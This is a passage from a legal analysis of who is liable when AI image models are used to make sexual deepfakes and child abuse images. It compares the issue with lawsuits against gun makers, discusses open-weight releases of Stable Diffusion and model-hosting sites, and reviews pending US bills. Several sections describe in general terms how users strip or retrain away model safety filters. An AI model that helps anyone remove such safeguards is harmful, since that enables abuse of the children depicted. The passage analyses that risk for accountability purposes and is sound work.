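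Mexico's main allegation was that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew to be breaking the law. The Court doubted that this alone could be aiding and abetting, since the makers treated these dealers the same as honest ones. The morphine wholesaler in *Direct Sales*, by contrast, had given its criminal customer special discounts. The allegation was also implausible because the makers sold to independent distributors, not to dealers, and Mexico neither named the dealers nor explained how the makers would have identified them.

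Mexico also complained that the makers had not imposed controls on their distributors and dealers. The Court called this a failure to stop other people's crimes, which rarely counts as helping to commit them, and cited its decision in *Taamneh*.

Mexico's allegations about design and marketing added little. The military-style rifles it pointed to are widely legal and popular with ordinary buyers. Guns with Spanish names or pictures from Mexican history might appeal to law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to the cartels. The makers also did not become accomplices by declining to develop serial numbers that criminals could not remove.

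Suppliers of image models can rely on the point about serial numbers against claims of aiding and abetting. The reasoning about dealers helps an app company much less, because the company deals directly with its users.

The Court did not decide whether the makers had been careless, because the Act barred negligence claims. It also did not settle which state laws can serve as the predicate, according to the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Thomas suggested that a claimant might first need a separate finding that the company had broken the law. That would make the exception nearly useless, since prosecutors seldom charge gun makers. Justice Jackson thought Mexico's case failed because it had not tied its claims to particular violations and was attacking practices that legislatures had chosen not to prohibit, as Howe (2025) recounts in *Justices reject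 Mexico’s suit against gun manufacturers*.

### Marketing and "reasonable controls"

In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 had already found a way to use the predicate exception to sue the companies that made and sold the killer's rifle. Their negligent entrustment claim failed. They argued that selling such a rifle to civilians at all was careless, but the Connecticut Supreme Court required some reason to think that the person who received the gun from the seller was dangerous.

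The court allowed the families to proceed with their claim that the marketing had promoted the rifle for violent, illegal use, in breach of Connecticut's general law on unfair trade practices. It held that Congress had not meant to protect companies that promote weapons "for illegal, criminal purposes". The gun maker, Remington, eventually settled for $73 million, according to Beecher Local's *Glock can’t appeal judge’s greenlighting of Chicago’s ‘switches’ suit* (2026). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the killer, which would have been the hardest part of the case to prove.

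Several states have since passed laws designed to fit the exception. New York's law requires gun companies to adopt reasonable controls to stop people from unlawfully possessing, using or selling their products. Maryland's law forbids a company from "knowingly" contributing to public harm through conduct that is unlawful or "unreasonable under the totality of the circumstances", according to the Baltimore City Circuit Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). New Jersey's law covers companies that knowingly or recklessly contribute to a public nuisance, according to TheGunMag.

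These laws combine a negligence test, whether the company's conduct was unreasonable, with a test of what the company knew about the resulting danger. A company can violate New Jersey's law recklessly, but the federal Act appears to limit the effect of that standard because the Act's predicate exception covers only knowing violations.

The industry's trade association asked the federal courts to strike down New York's law. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit refused, holding that the federal Act did not rule out every use of the state law and that the state law was not unconstitutionally vague. A company can still argue that the Act bars a particular suit. The Superior Court of New Jersey cited the decision in its *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) when it rejected a similar vagueness challenge to New Jersey's law.

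### Glock pistols and the "switch"

The suits against the Austrian gun maker Glock and its American subsidiary come closest to the problem of a company that knows how people misuse its product and leaves the design unchanged. An ordinary Glock pistol fires once for each pull of the trigger. A "switch", a dime-sized device that costs as little as $20, pushes down the internal trigger bar so that the gun keeps firing. According to the Baltimore complaint, fitting one can take less than five minutes, and the converted pistol can fire 30 rounds in two seconds. Glock does not make switches, and federal law treats a switch as an illegal machine gun even when it is not attached to a pistol.

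Chicago brought the first of the suits in 2024, according to the City of Chicago (2024), and several states and cities followed. They allege three things that a claimant would also want to prove against an AI company:

- **Knowledge.** Glock's founder test-fired a converted pistol in the 1980s, and people later posted switches to the company's headquarters.
- **A safer design.** Pistols from several competitors have a rail where the switch would go. New Jersey alleges that Glock itself has shown in Europe that it can make conversion harder.
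- **Encouragement.** Minnesota says that Glock advertised automatic fire as "fun", although it does not sell its automatic pistol to American civilians.

In Capitol Fax's *Judge refuses to dismiss lawsuit filed by Chicago against Glock, others* (2025), Chicago's mayor said the city's police had recovered over 1,300 converted Glocks by 2024. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock* (2025) that gunshot sensors in Minneapolis recorded 16 incidents of automatic fire in 2020 and 257 in 2023. The recovered guns are better evidence against Glock than the sensor data, because the sensors record automatic fire from any make of gun.

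Glock argues that its pistols are safe as sold and that criminals cause the harm by illegally altering them. That defence has not yet ended any of the five suits with a known ruling.

| Suit | Ruling on Glock's motion to dismiss | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Denied, 21 August 2025 | Glock allegedly foresaw the conversions, so they do not break the chain of causation |
| Chicago | Denied, 18 September 2025 | The city adequately alleged unfair and deceptive practices |
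| New Jersey | Denied, 14 October 2025 | Refusing to redesign despite workable alternatives can support a claim for a defective design |
| Seattle | Denied, 15 December 2025 | The federal Act does not bar the suit |
| Baltimore and Maryland | Denied, 23 March 2026 | Continuing to sell a design known to accept switches can be a knowing violation of Maryland's law |

### Whether knowledge creates a duty to redesign

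These judges assumed that the allegations were true and asked whether the claims could succeed. None of them held that Glock had to change its pistols, but their reasoning suggests that a maker's knowledge of a common modification matters differently under each kind of claim.

In negligence, a maker that knows its product is being misused can foresee the danger, and the Hennepin County judge held that selling the design unchanged could then breach the duty of care. New York's court took a narrower view of duty in *Hamilton*, but the plaintiff Fox objected to how the makers distributed their guns, not to a feature they could remove.

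Knowledge can also count as intent. Under Minnesota law, a company creates a public nuisance only if it endangers the public intentionally. The judge held that if a company learns it is causing harm and carries on, it intends the harm that follows. This is almost the opposite of the rule in *Cox*, where continuing to serve known infringers did not prove intent. Several of the Grok suits include nuisance claims, and a court that followed Minnesota's approach could find that xAI intended any public harm its image tools caused after January 2026, when the attorneys general wrote to the company.

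The test for aiding and abetting depends on which law applies. Minnesota civil law requires a defendant to know of the wrong and give substantial help or encouragement, but not to want the wrong to succeed. The New Jersey judge had to address the stricter test in the Mexico case. She found that the state's allegations "approach" culpable participation, because Glock had "deliberately designed" pistols that were easy to convert. That part of her ruling is open to doubt. If declining to improve serial numbers was not aiding and abetting, then keeping a convertible design may not be either, unless Glock kept it to attract buyers who wanted automatic fire. The advertisements are better evidence of that purpose than the trigger bar. Her decision did not depend on this point alone, since the state also relied on New Jersey's product liability and gun-industry laws.

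Glock has since introduced a "V Series" of pistols and promoted them as harder to modify, according to *Maryland's Liability Lawsuit Against Glock Advances*, an article on the gun-rights site Mr. Colion Noir. If so, the company will find it hard to argue that a safer design is impractical.

The litigation is still growing. Delaware sued Glock in October 2026 (Reynolds (2026), *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*). Minnesota's suit was still pending in mid-November, when a sheriff announced the seizure of nearly 1,000 switches (O'Neal (2026), *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*). None of the cases appears to have a reported trial verdict.

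Appeals may change how these cases come out. On 24 April 2026 the Chicago judge again refused to let Glock appeal before trial. But Beecher Local reports that in February the Illinois Supreme Court had ordered a lower court to hear Smith & Wesson's appeal on the same federal question, in suits over a mass shooting at a parade in Highland Park. Maryland's highest court has affirmed the dismissal of climate suits that included nuisance claims against energy companies, according to Jones Day's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of State Climate Change Suits* (2026). That ruling may weaken Baltimore's ordinary nuisance claim against Glock, but the trial judge had already said it would not affect the claim under Maryland's gun-industry statute.

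Some states have banned the sale of convertible pistols instead of waiting for the courts. A federal judge temporarily blocked Connecticut's ban (Dwyer (2026), *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). She thought it probably violated the Second Amendment, and that the state had not adequately explained why it needed to regulate a pistol made on 1 October but not an identical one made the day before (Hutchison (2026), *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*). Glock sued over Maryland's ban in November (Knighton (2026), *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*). The Minnesota and New Jersey judges had held that the Second Amendment did not prevent the suits they were hearing. But an order to redesign could still face the same challenge as a ban if it kept Glock's existing pistols off the market.

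### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers have no equivalent of the 2005 Act, although some bills would give them legal protection. The girl can therefore sue for negligence or defective design without first proving that the app company knowingly broke a statute. Mexico's case turned out as it did partly because Congress had chosen to protect gun makers, and an AI company cannot rely on that reason. But the girl could still lose. Fox lost four years before Congress passed the Act, because New York's court found no duty.

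The company behind a hosted image app is in a much worse position on that question than a gun maker. Glock cannot take back a pistol or stop its owner from fitting a switch. The app company can refuse any request, so it seems best placed to prevent the harm, a condition the makers in *Hamilton* did not meet. The worry about unlimited claimants is also smaller, because the company's own servers process a photograph of each victim. A developer that publishes a model for download is more like Glock, particularly if users must alter the model before it will produce abusive images.

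The neighbour used the app as the company supplied it. That makes the app more like a pistol that fires automatically when it leaves the factory than one that accepts a switch. The company therefore could not argue that someone else had altered its product, the defence that worked for the machine maker in *Robinson* and that Glock is now trying.

Other differences favour AI companies. Gunshot victims have physical injuries, so the gun cases do not help the girl if her injury is purely emotional. Models also produce pictures and text, which the First Amendment often protects. The New Jersey judge treated Glock's design and distribution as conduct and its advertising only as evidence, and the girl's lawyers could similarly argue that leaving out a safeguard is conduct. An AI company would reply that a safeguard on an image model limits which pictures people can make, while a rail inside a pistol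 does not affect what people can express. That reply is strong for satire or consensual nudity, which a broad filter might block, but very weak for a sexual picture of a recognisable nine-year-old.

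## Developers who release model weights

Of the companies in the example, the larger firm had the least direct connection to the girl's picture. After it published its model's weights (the model's parameters), it could not see how people used the small company's copy or withdraw that copy.

The firm also could not stop people from removing its safeguards. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that anyone running the first version of Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, on their own computer could turn off the filter supplied with it by editing the code. They call licence terms against abuse "effectively unenforceable" for such a model. That seems right for anonymous users, but a releaser could still enforce its licence against a business that trades under its own name.

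### Why most of the fault arises at release

A developer that releases model weights can do little about misuse afterwards, so a court will mostly judge it on what it knew and did when it published the model. It could not have known about the specific misuse then, so the standards that matter are recklessness and negligence. Under those standards, the developer's lack of control counts against it to some extent, because a company that cannot repair its model later has more reason to test it before release.

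Mojica-Hanke and colleagues put the decisive moment slightly later, when the user downloads the model. If the larger firm released its model in 2024 and someone downloaded it in 2026, a court would apply the standards of 2026. The firm would have to keep updating the copy it offers or take it down. The researchers warn that this may be impossible with long-term archives, which preserve files unchanged.

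That rule is reasonable for a company that still promotes its model, but harsh on a researcher who uploaded one for a paper and moved on. The intent requirement should help the researcher, since someone who has forgotten about an upload has hardly accepted the risk that a stranger will misuse it.

The question is even harder when others have modified the model. The researchers think the original developer may remain liable even if criminal liability shifts mainly to whoever modified the model last. A court would probably need to ask who gave the model the ability to make the abusive picture. If the larger firm's model could already undress people in pictures, the small company changed little by retraining it to produce more lifelike skin. If the larger firm had kept sexual images out of the training data and the small company put them back, the larger firm has a much better defence.

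American negligence law could produce a similar result. Developers publish weights partly to let others retrain the model, so retraining is foreseeable and does not automatically break the chain of causation. As in the Glock suits, the parties would argue about how easy the developer made the dangerous alteration.

### When the releaser learns of abuse

Suppose the police tell the larger firm in June that the small company's app, built on the larger firm's model, has produced CSAM. The firm cannot undo the download, but it still has to decide whether to keep offering the weights.

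By the time of any download after June, the firm knows more about the danger. That knowledge would not make it an accomplice under US federal law, because it still does not want anyone to commit a crime. But a negligence claimant could treat the decision to keep offering the file as a separate act of carelessness. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to respond promptly, and to consider removing a model proven capable of making CSAM if other measures do not work. Removal would not affect copies on other sites, so a later victim would have to show that the abuser's copy came from the firm's page after June.

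The firm's relationship with the small company matters too. If the firm sold the company technical support after hearing from the police, it would be helping a particular business that it knew was producing CSAM.

A court would treat each new version of a model as a new release and judge it in light of everything the firm had learned from earlier versions. If a firm found a weakness in version 1 and fixed it in version 2, it would find it very hard to explain why the weakness was back in version 3. Plaintiffs now accuse Stability AI of doing roughly this.

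### The versions of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It had trained the model on images from LAION-5B, a huge dataset compiled from the web with little filtering. In December 2023 a Stanford study found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. LAION, the organisation that created the dataset, published a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original.

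In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2 of Stable Diffusion, after filtering adult material out of the training data. Michigan Public reports that the company said it did this to restrict the model's ability to generate CSAM. Some users were angry, and one called the change "censorship". Version 2.1 continued the training with a much more lenient filter, according to *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023). Stability AI released the next major version, SDXL, in July 2023 and did not state in its technical report how much sexual material was in the training data.

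Kamachee and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and other institutions compared how people used the three generations. They searched for the words "nsfw" (not safe for work), "nude" and "naked" on Civitai, a site where users share adapted models and the pictures made with them. They also counted the adapted models with a sexual tag.

| Version | Sexual material in the training data | Search results for the three words | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per 100 others |
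|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Largely unfiltered | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The fall from 37,075 sexual models to 186 is a poor measure of the filter's effect, because version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. The ratios in the last column imply that people also made about 80 times fewer non-sexual models from it than from version 1. The drop from 49 to 20 sexual models per 100 non-sexual ones is a fairer measure, and it is still large. But that drop may have other causes too. Version 2 also used a different text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, and users complained that it was bad at celebrities and artists' styles. The study also counts sexual content of every kind, including lawful pictures of invented adults. And people who disliked version 2 could go on using version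 1, so the figures are not evidence that the filter reduced the total amount of abuse.

Tests of the models' own output show smaller differences. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), sexual test prompts produced inappropriate images about 35% of the time with version 1.4 and 29% with version 2. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that filtering had not eliminated sexual content from version 2.1. It also found that SDXL produced less sexually explicit material than the earlier versions, although SDXL has the highest ratio of sexual models on Civitai. These findings are compatible because Civitai's users mostly work with retrained models. For a claim against the original developer, how easily others can retrain a model may matter more than what it produces at release.

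### The claims against Stability AI

The July 2026 claims against Stability AI, part of the minors' class action over Grok, concern an app that allegedly used the company's image tools to make pictures of the three Tennessee teenagers. According to Lieff Cabraser, the proposed class covers everyone in the United States whose real childhood images were turned into sexual content with an app built on Stability AI's models.

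According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs mainly accuse Stability AI of releasing version 1 despite knowing that its training data contained CSAM, and of then weakening version 2's protections because users found them "prude" and "unpopular". Michigan Public quotes one of the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying that the company knew how to prevent such content but "chose not to for profit".

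Stability AI called any suggestion that safety was not a top priority "categorically wrong". It said it had "implemented robust safeguards" and worked to strengthen them with civil society groups and other technology companies. No ruling on the claims against it appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

The Stanford study appeared 16 months after version 1 and also after SDXL, so it cannot show what Stability AI knew when it released either model. To support the first accusation, the plaintiffs would need internal documents or earlier warnings. The study is better evidence about anything the company continued to distribute after December 2023.

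The second accusation is stronger. If the company filtered its data in November 2022 to prevent CSAM, it understood the risk and had a feasible way to reduce it. Dropping that precaution to win back users would be good evidence of carelessness and perhaps of recklessness. But the plaintiffs still have to prove that Stability AI dropped it, and the company can cite SDXL's relatively mild output as evidence that it didn't. Its training records should settle the question.

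Causation may be the hardest part, because the two accusations concern different versions. If the app used version 1, any later weakening of the safeguards did not affect these plaintiffs. If it used SDXL, Stability AI could argue that the app's maker would otherwise have built on version 1, which nobody could withdraw by then. A court might be unsympathetic to a company that defends one release by pointing to the dangers of another, but the usual test is whether the injury would probably have happened anyway.

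The claims that require knowledge, such as those under Masha's Law, look weakest. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Stability AI knew about the man who made the pictures, and a developer that releases weights normally has no way to learn of such users. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the company knew its models could generate CSAM, and general knowledge of that kind supports negligence. Stability AI can blame the app's maker and the user, though a similar argument failed in its dispute with Getty. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the court in that case refused to shift responsibility from the developer to users for trademarks in generated pictures.

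### Adapted models and the sites that host them

Much of the abuse involves models that someone has adapted. An adapter is a small file that changes what a larger model produces, for example by teaching it a sexual style or a particular person's face. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, made it possible to teach a model someone's appearance from three to five photographs, which could come from a family's social media page.

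Civitai said that users trained 446,000 adapters on its site in 2024. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 56% of images on the site were sexual in October 2023 and 73% were six months later. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some models on Hugging Face were designed to make sexual images of celebrities, including people who were minors in the source photographs. Hugging Face left some of these models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

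In May 2026 the same researchers searched the two sites for terms associated with abusive models and found over 29,000 results. The figure is a poor measure of abuse because the terms included ordinary words such as "realistic" and "girl". The 5,000 models from Civitai are better evidence because people made them to imitate real individuals, though not necessarily all for sexual pictures.

A victim might therefore have several possible defendants besides the user.

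| Defendant | What it contributed | What its fault is likely to depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | The general ability to make realistic pictures | The safeguards it left out when it released the model |
| Maker of the adapter | A particular face or a sexual style | What the adapter was for |
| Host | Storage and search, and sometimes training | When it learned about the file and how fast it acted |

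The maker of an adapter designed for CSAM has no serious defence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say that offering such a file makes the intent to support abuse clear. But the abilities needed to make abusive images may be split between files. One person uploads an adapter that reproduces an actress's face, another uploads one for nudity, and a user combines them at home. Each maker can point to a lawful use for their file, and the user is the last person to have modified the model. The maker of the face adapter has a weaker defence if the adapter's sample pictures show the actress undressed.

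Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that a user stores if it has no actual knowledge of the material and acts promptly once it does. British law gives hosts similar protection under the new offences of supplying abusive tools. A site that left a model up for five months after receiving a clear complaint would probably lose both protections. However, a complaint about a model may be less clear than one about a picture, because a moderator cannot tell what a file of parameters does by looking at it. It would help if complainants included the file's description and sample images.

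German prosecutors might also consider the offence of running a criminal trading platform online, which dates from 2021. It could cover a site for exchanging models made for CSAM, though Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that the courts have not settled how far the offence extends.

American hosts have stronger protection against civil suits. In *Apple defeats CSAM claims as US judge says Section 230 bars complaint*, Swift (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed claims that Apple had negligently used less effective tools for detecting CSAM. A model host would argue that Section 230 also bars claims over its failure to screen uploads. Its argument is weaker if it trains the adapter or generates the picture on its own servers, because the content is then partly its own work. Eric Goldman's blog reports rulings in *Bouck v. Meta* and its companion case that support this distinction, so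 a host that only recommends other people's adapters may still be protected.

### How far safeguards can survive modification

Whether a developer was careless in releasing model weights depends on which precautions were available to it. Arkansas put this principle into a law passed in April 2025, which lets the state's attorney general sue a developer whose image technology someone used to make a deepfake if the developer did not have "reasonable safeguards". A filter that a user can delete in a minute seems unlikely to count as one.

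Filtering the training data lasts longer because a user must then teach the model what it never learned. Developers could do this before Stable Diffusion existed. OpenAI reported filtering sexual material from the training data of its image model DALL-E 2, which it released as a hosted service in April 2022. But filters vary in quality. Alibaba says it filtered the data for its open-weight video model Wan 2.1, yet the Wan 2 family accounted for 40% of the model search results that Kamachee and colleagues found on sexual Reddit forums, compared with 16% on ordinary ones. With enough retraining, a user can teach any model to produce nudity.

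Developers can also train a finished model to suppress sexual content. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from 4,703 test prompts contained 646 detected nude body parts. Further training reduced the number to 15. That result applies to the model as its developer would release it, before users alter it, and most methods of this kind are fragile. Kamachee and colleagues report that users can partly undo them with carefully written prompts or by retraining the model on a few examples. The most durable method they describe withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images (each step is one small update to the parameters), but longer retraining may still undo it.

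Current research can therefore make removal slower and more expensive, but cannot prevent it. Kamachee and colleagues argue that making removal harder is still worthwhile because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They draw a comparison with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

The comparison has a weakness, because teenagers do not have to defeat the safeguard themselves. Suppose ten companies want to turn a model into an undressing app and the safeguard stops nine of them. If every customer goes to the tenth, the number of abusive pictures may hardly fall. The safeguard helps most if it also makes the remaining app worse, more expensive or harder to find. In court, the girl would have to show that the safeguard would probably have stopped the company behind her picture.

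A careful releaser would at least find out how easily its model's safeguards can be removed. It could retrain a copy on lawful adult images before publication, or offer the model as a hosted service first and watch what users try to do. Few developers seem to run the retraining test. None of the developers of ten popular open-weight video models reported testing for misuse after retraining, and only one replied when Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten for more information. One possible reason, according to Ramakrishnan, is that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, omitting the test would not be reasonable merely because the omission is widespread.

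### Whether open releases deserve lighter treatment

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its recitals, putting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market. The directive does apply if the supplier charges a price, or if the supplier takes personal data in exchange and uses the data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

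If a business builds exempt software into a commercial product, a victim can claim against the business but not against the volunteers who wrote the software. In the example, the small company would be liable for defects in the model it downloaded. The larger firm's liability would depend on why it gave the model away. A university that publishes a model for research is probably exempt, but a company that does so to attract customers to a paid service may not be.

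A developer could lose the exemption because its licence prohibits abuse, which would be perverse. The recitals describe open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute. Five of the ten video models in the study had licences that forbid non-consensual intimate images, so a strict court might hold that they are not free software.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because the scope of product liability in the United States is limited in some situations, and he lists open-source release as one of them.

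Supporters of lighter treatment can point to the benefits of open release. Researchers can examine a published model without its developer's permission, and small companies can build on it without depending on a few large suppliers. People who run a model at home do not have to send their photographs or prompts to anyone. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues worry that German law could unintentionally criminalize researchers who share their models. Kamachee and colleagues also accept that open models have important benefits, and want developers to reduce the risks without abandoning open release.

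The main opposing argument is that a release is irreversible. A developer can fix a bad filter on a hosted service the same afternoon, but people may keep using a badly prepared open model for years. Privacy also protects an abuser who runs the model on his own computer, since nobody can notice 7,000 pictures of one child there. An exemption for non-commercial releases addresses neither problem, because a free model can do as much harm as one that earns money.

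A negligence standard can take account of both sides without an exemption. A court could excuse a university laboratory from a long staged release that only a large company could afford, and still expect it to remove sexual material from the training data of a model that makes realistic pictures of people. A laboratory that had removed this material would have a defence if someone spent weeks retraining the model to make CSAM.

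## Bills that would set a fault standard for AI developers

American legislators have proposed several bills that would set how careful a developer must be, so that courts would not have to work it out from cases about other technologies. The federal AI LEAD Act and STOP CSAM Act would make it easier to sue developers or online services, while the federal RISE Act and Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would make it harder to sue developers. As of early December 2026, none of the four appears to have passed a legislative chamber, and the federal bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

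### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced this bill in September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, AI systems would be products in federal law, and a developer would be liable for harm in any of four situations:

- It "failed to exercise reasonable care" in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
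- The system did not live up to an express promise or description.
- The system was defective and "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

A claimant would not have to prove carelessness in a case about a broken promise or a dangerous defect. A developer would be liable for the defect even if it had "exercised all possible care".

Under the bill, the girl would not have to persuade a court that an app is a product, and she could recover for emotional distress or damage to her reputation without a physical injury. The company would also find it harder to rely on the neighbour's misuse as a defence, because misuse of this kind is foreseeable. She would still have to prove that the company's failure was a proximate cause of her harm. For a claim of careless design, she would also have to identify a reasonable alternative design, unless the company's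 design was "manifestly unreasonable". It is unclear whether that requirement also applies to the strict liability claim.

The bill has no exemption for open-source models. It covers a developer whose model generated the picture, whether the developer runs the model or publishes its weights. The larger firm in the example would avoid strict liability if a "substantial modification" was the sole cause of the harm. Changes that the firm authorised or could reasonably have anticipated do not count, so retraining usually would not qualify.

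If the developer was a party to the case and could pay, a court would have to dismiss a business that merely offered the developer's system unchanged. The business would not be liable under the bill for ignoring complaints about the neighbour, even though it could have closed his account. The girl could still sue it for negligence, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The neighbour would count as a "deployer", because the bill's definition includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. His intentional misuse would make him liable as if he were a developer.

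Victims could sue individually or as a class, and the federal and state attorneys general could also sue. A claimant would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and that period would not run while the claimant was a child. The bill does not mention Section 230, so a company could still argue that the section protects it because its user created the picture.

Supporters regard the bill as an ordinary extension of existing law. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition pointed out that product liability already covers products ranging from car brakes to aspirin. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin argued that the prospect of lawsuits would force companies to design for safety.

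The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that the bill may be unfair because it would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. That objection is weak against liability for careless design, since companies already had good reason to take care, but stronger against strict liability. Ramakrishnan's concern that strict liability discourages useful features would also apply to the bill.

In August 2026, PolicyRisk's page on the *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill only as introduced. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a similar bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026.

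### The STOP CSAM Act

The STOP CSAM Act would apply to online services generally. In the version reported to the U.S. Senate (2025), a victim could sue a service for the "intentional, knowing, or reckless" hosting or storing of CSAM or making it available to anyone. A victim could also sue a service or an app store that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted certain child sexual offences, or aided and abetted them. Section 230 would not be a defence, and there would be no time limit for suing.

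A successful claimant would receive compensation for actual harm or a fixed $300,000, and the court could add punitive damages. An app with 200 victims could owe $60 million before any punitive damages. The bill would also create a criminal offence with a higher fault standard. To be guilty, a service would have to intentionally host CSAM or make it available, or "knowingly promote or facilitate" one of the listed offences.

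The bill would probably cover a hosted image app, because the app is an online service that stores pictures and delivers them to users. It probably would not cover a developer that only publishes weights, since the abusive picture is made and kept on someone else's computer. The bill does not help adults whose images were faked.

The main defence fits stored files better than generated ones. A service sued for knowingly or recklessly hosting CSAM or making it available can avoid liability by proving that it removed the material within a reasonable time, and no later than 48 hours after learning of it (two business days for smaller services). If the app company deleted the girl's picture the day after its moderator read the complaint, it might have a complete defence to this claim, even though its own model had made the picture and the neighbour had kept a copy.

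The defence does not apply to aiding and abetting, so the girl's lawyers would probably prefer that claim. They would argue that a company that knew its filter failed, and launched anyway, recklessly aided the neighbour. Accepting that argument would depart considerably from *Taamneh*, which required conscious and culpable participation. A court might be reluctant to do so, but the word "reckless" would add little if aiding and abetting still required purpose.

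The recklessness standard also worries the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF argues that a court could hold a website liable for CSAM it did not know it was hosting, for example because encryption prevented it from seeing users' files. The reported bill partly addresses this concern by providing that offering encryption could not by itself make a service liable, although a claimant could sometimes use it as evidence of intent. The objection is weak for an image app, because the app can read every request.

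According to Open States, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2025. PolicySoup's *STOP CSAM Act of 2025* shows that it was still waiting for a full Senate vote a year later.

### The RISE Act

The *RISE Act of 2025*, which Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's "errors" when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, and tell professionals about known failures. The immunity would not cover "recklessness or willful misconduct", so clients could still sue a qualifying developer on those grounds, but not for negligence.

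Abusive images fall outside this protection. The bill's definition of an error includes "fabricated" output, which fits a fake nude, but the neighbour was not serving a client. Even a doctor who used the app to undress a patient's photograph would not be providing a professional service. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) quotes her as saying that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", which is true for these images. In April 2026, AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

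### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. These developers would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on the model. A developer that met these conditions would therefore not be liable for critical harms that it caused through negligence alone.

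A critical harm means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal behaviour by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". Abusive images that users request do not meet that last requirement. The bill would therefore not take away the claims of people shown in Grok's pictures, even if hundreds of them had suffered serious psychological injury.

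PPC Land reports that OpenAI supported the bill and that critics called it unusually permissive. Its supporters could argue that no insurer would cover a loss on that scale, and that developers will disclose more about their models if they get something in return. But people injured in a catastrophe would then bear the losses caused by a developer's carelessness. The last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* was on 22 May 2026, when the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee.

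### SB 1047 and its successors

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, made the idea of a special duty for developers of the largest models prominent. The bill would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent their models from creating an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which sounded more like a guarantee. The state's attorney general, not victims, would have enforced the duty.

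Opponents said a developer could not foresee what strangers would do with a published model, and that the duty would discourage open releases. Supporters replied that negligence law already required reasonable care. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size rather than by how people used them. This objection is a good one for abusive images, because the image models people run at home cost far less than $100 million to train.

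Legislators then turned from a duty of care to disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law in late 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which mirrors them, according to the Daily Herald. These laws apply to the largest developers and cover large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, according to Lawfare. Injured people cannot sue under the Illinois law, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*.

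| Bill | Who is liable or protected | Harm covered | Fault standard | Safe harbour | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
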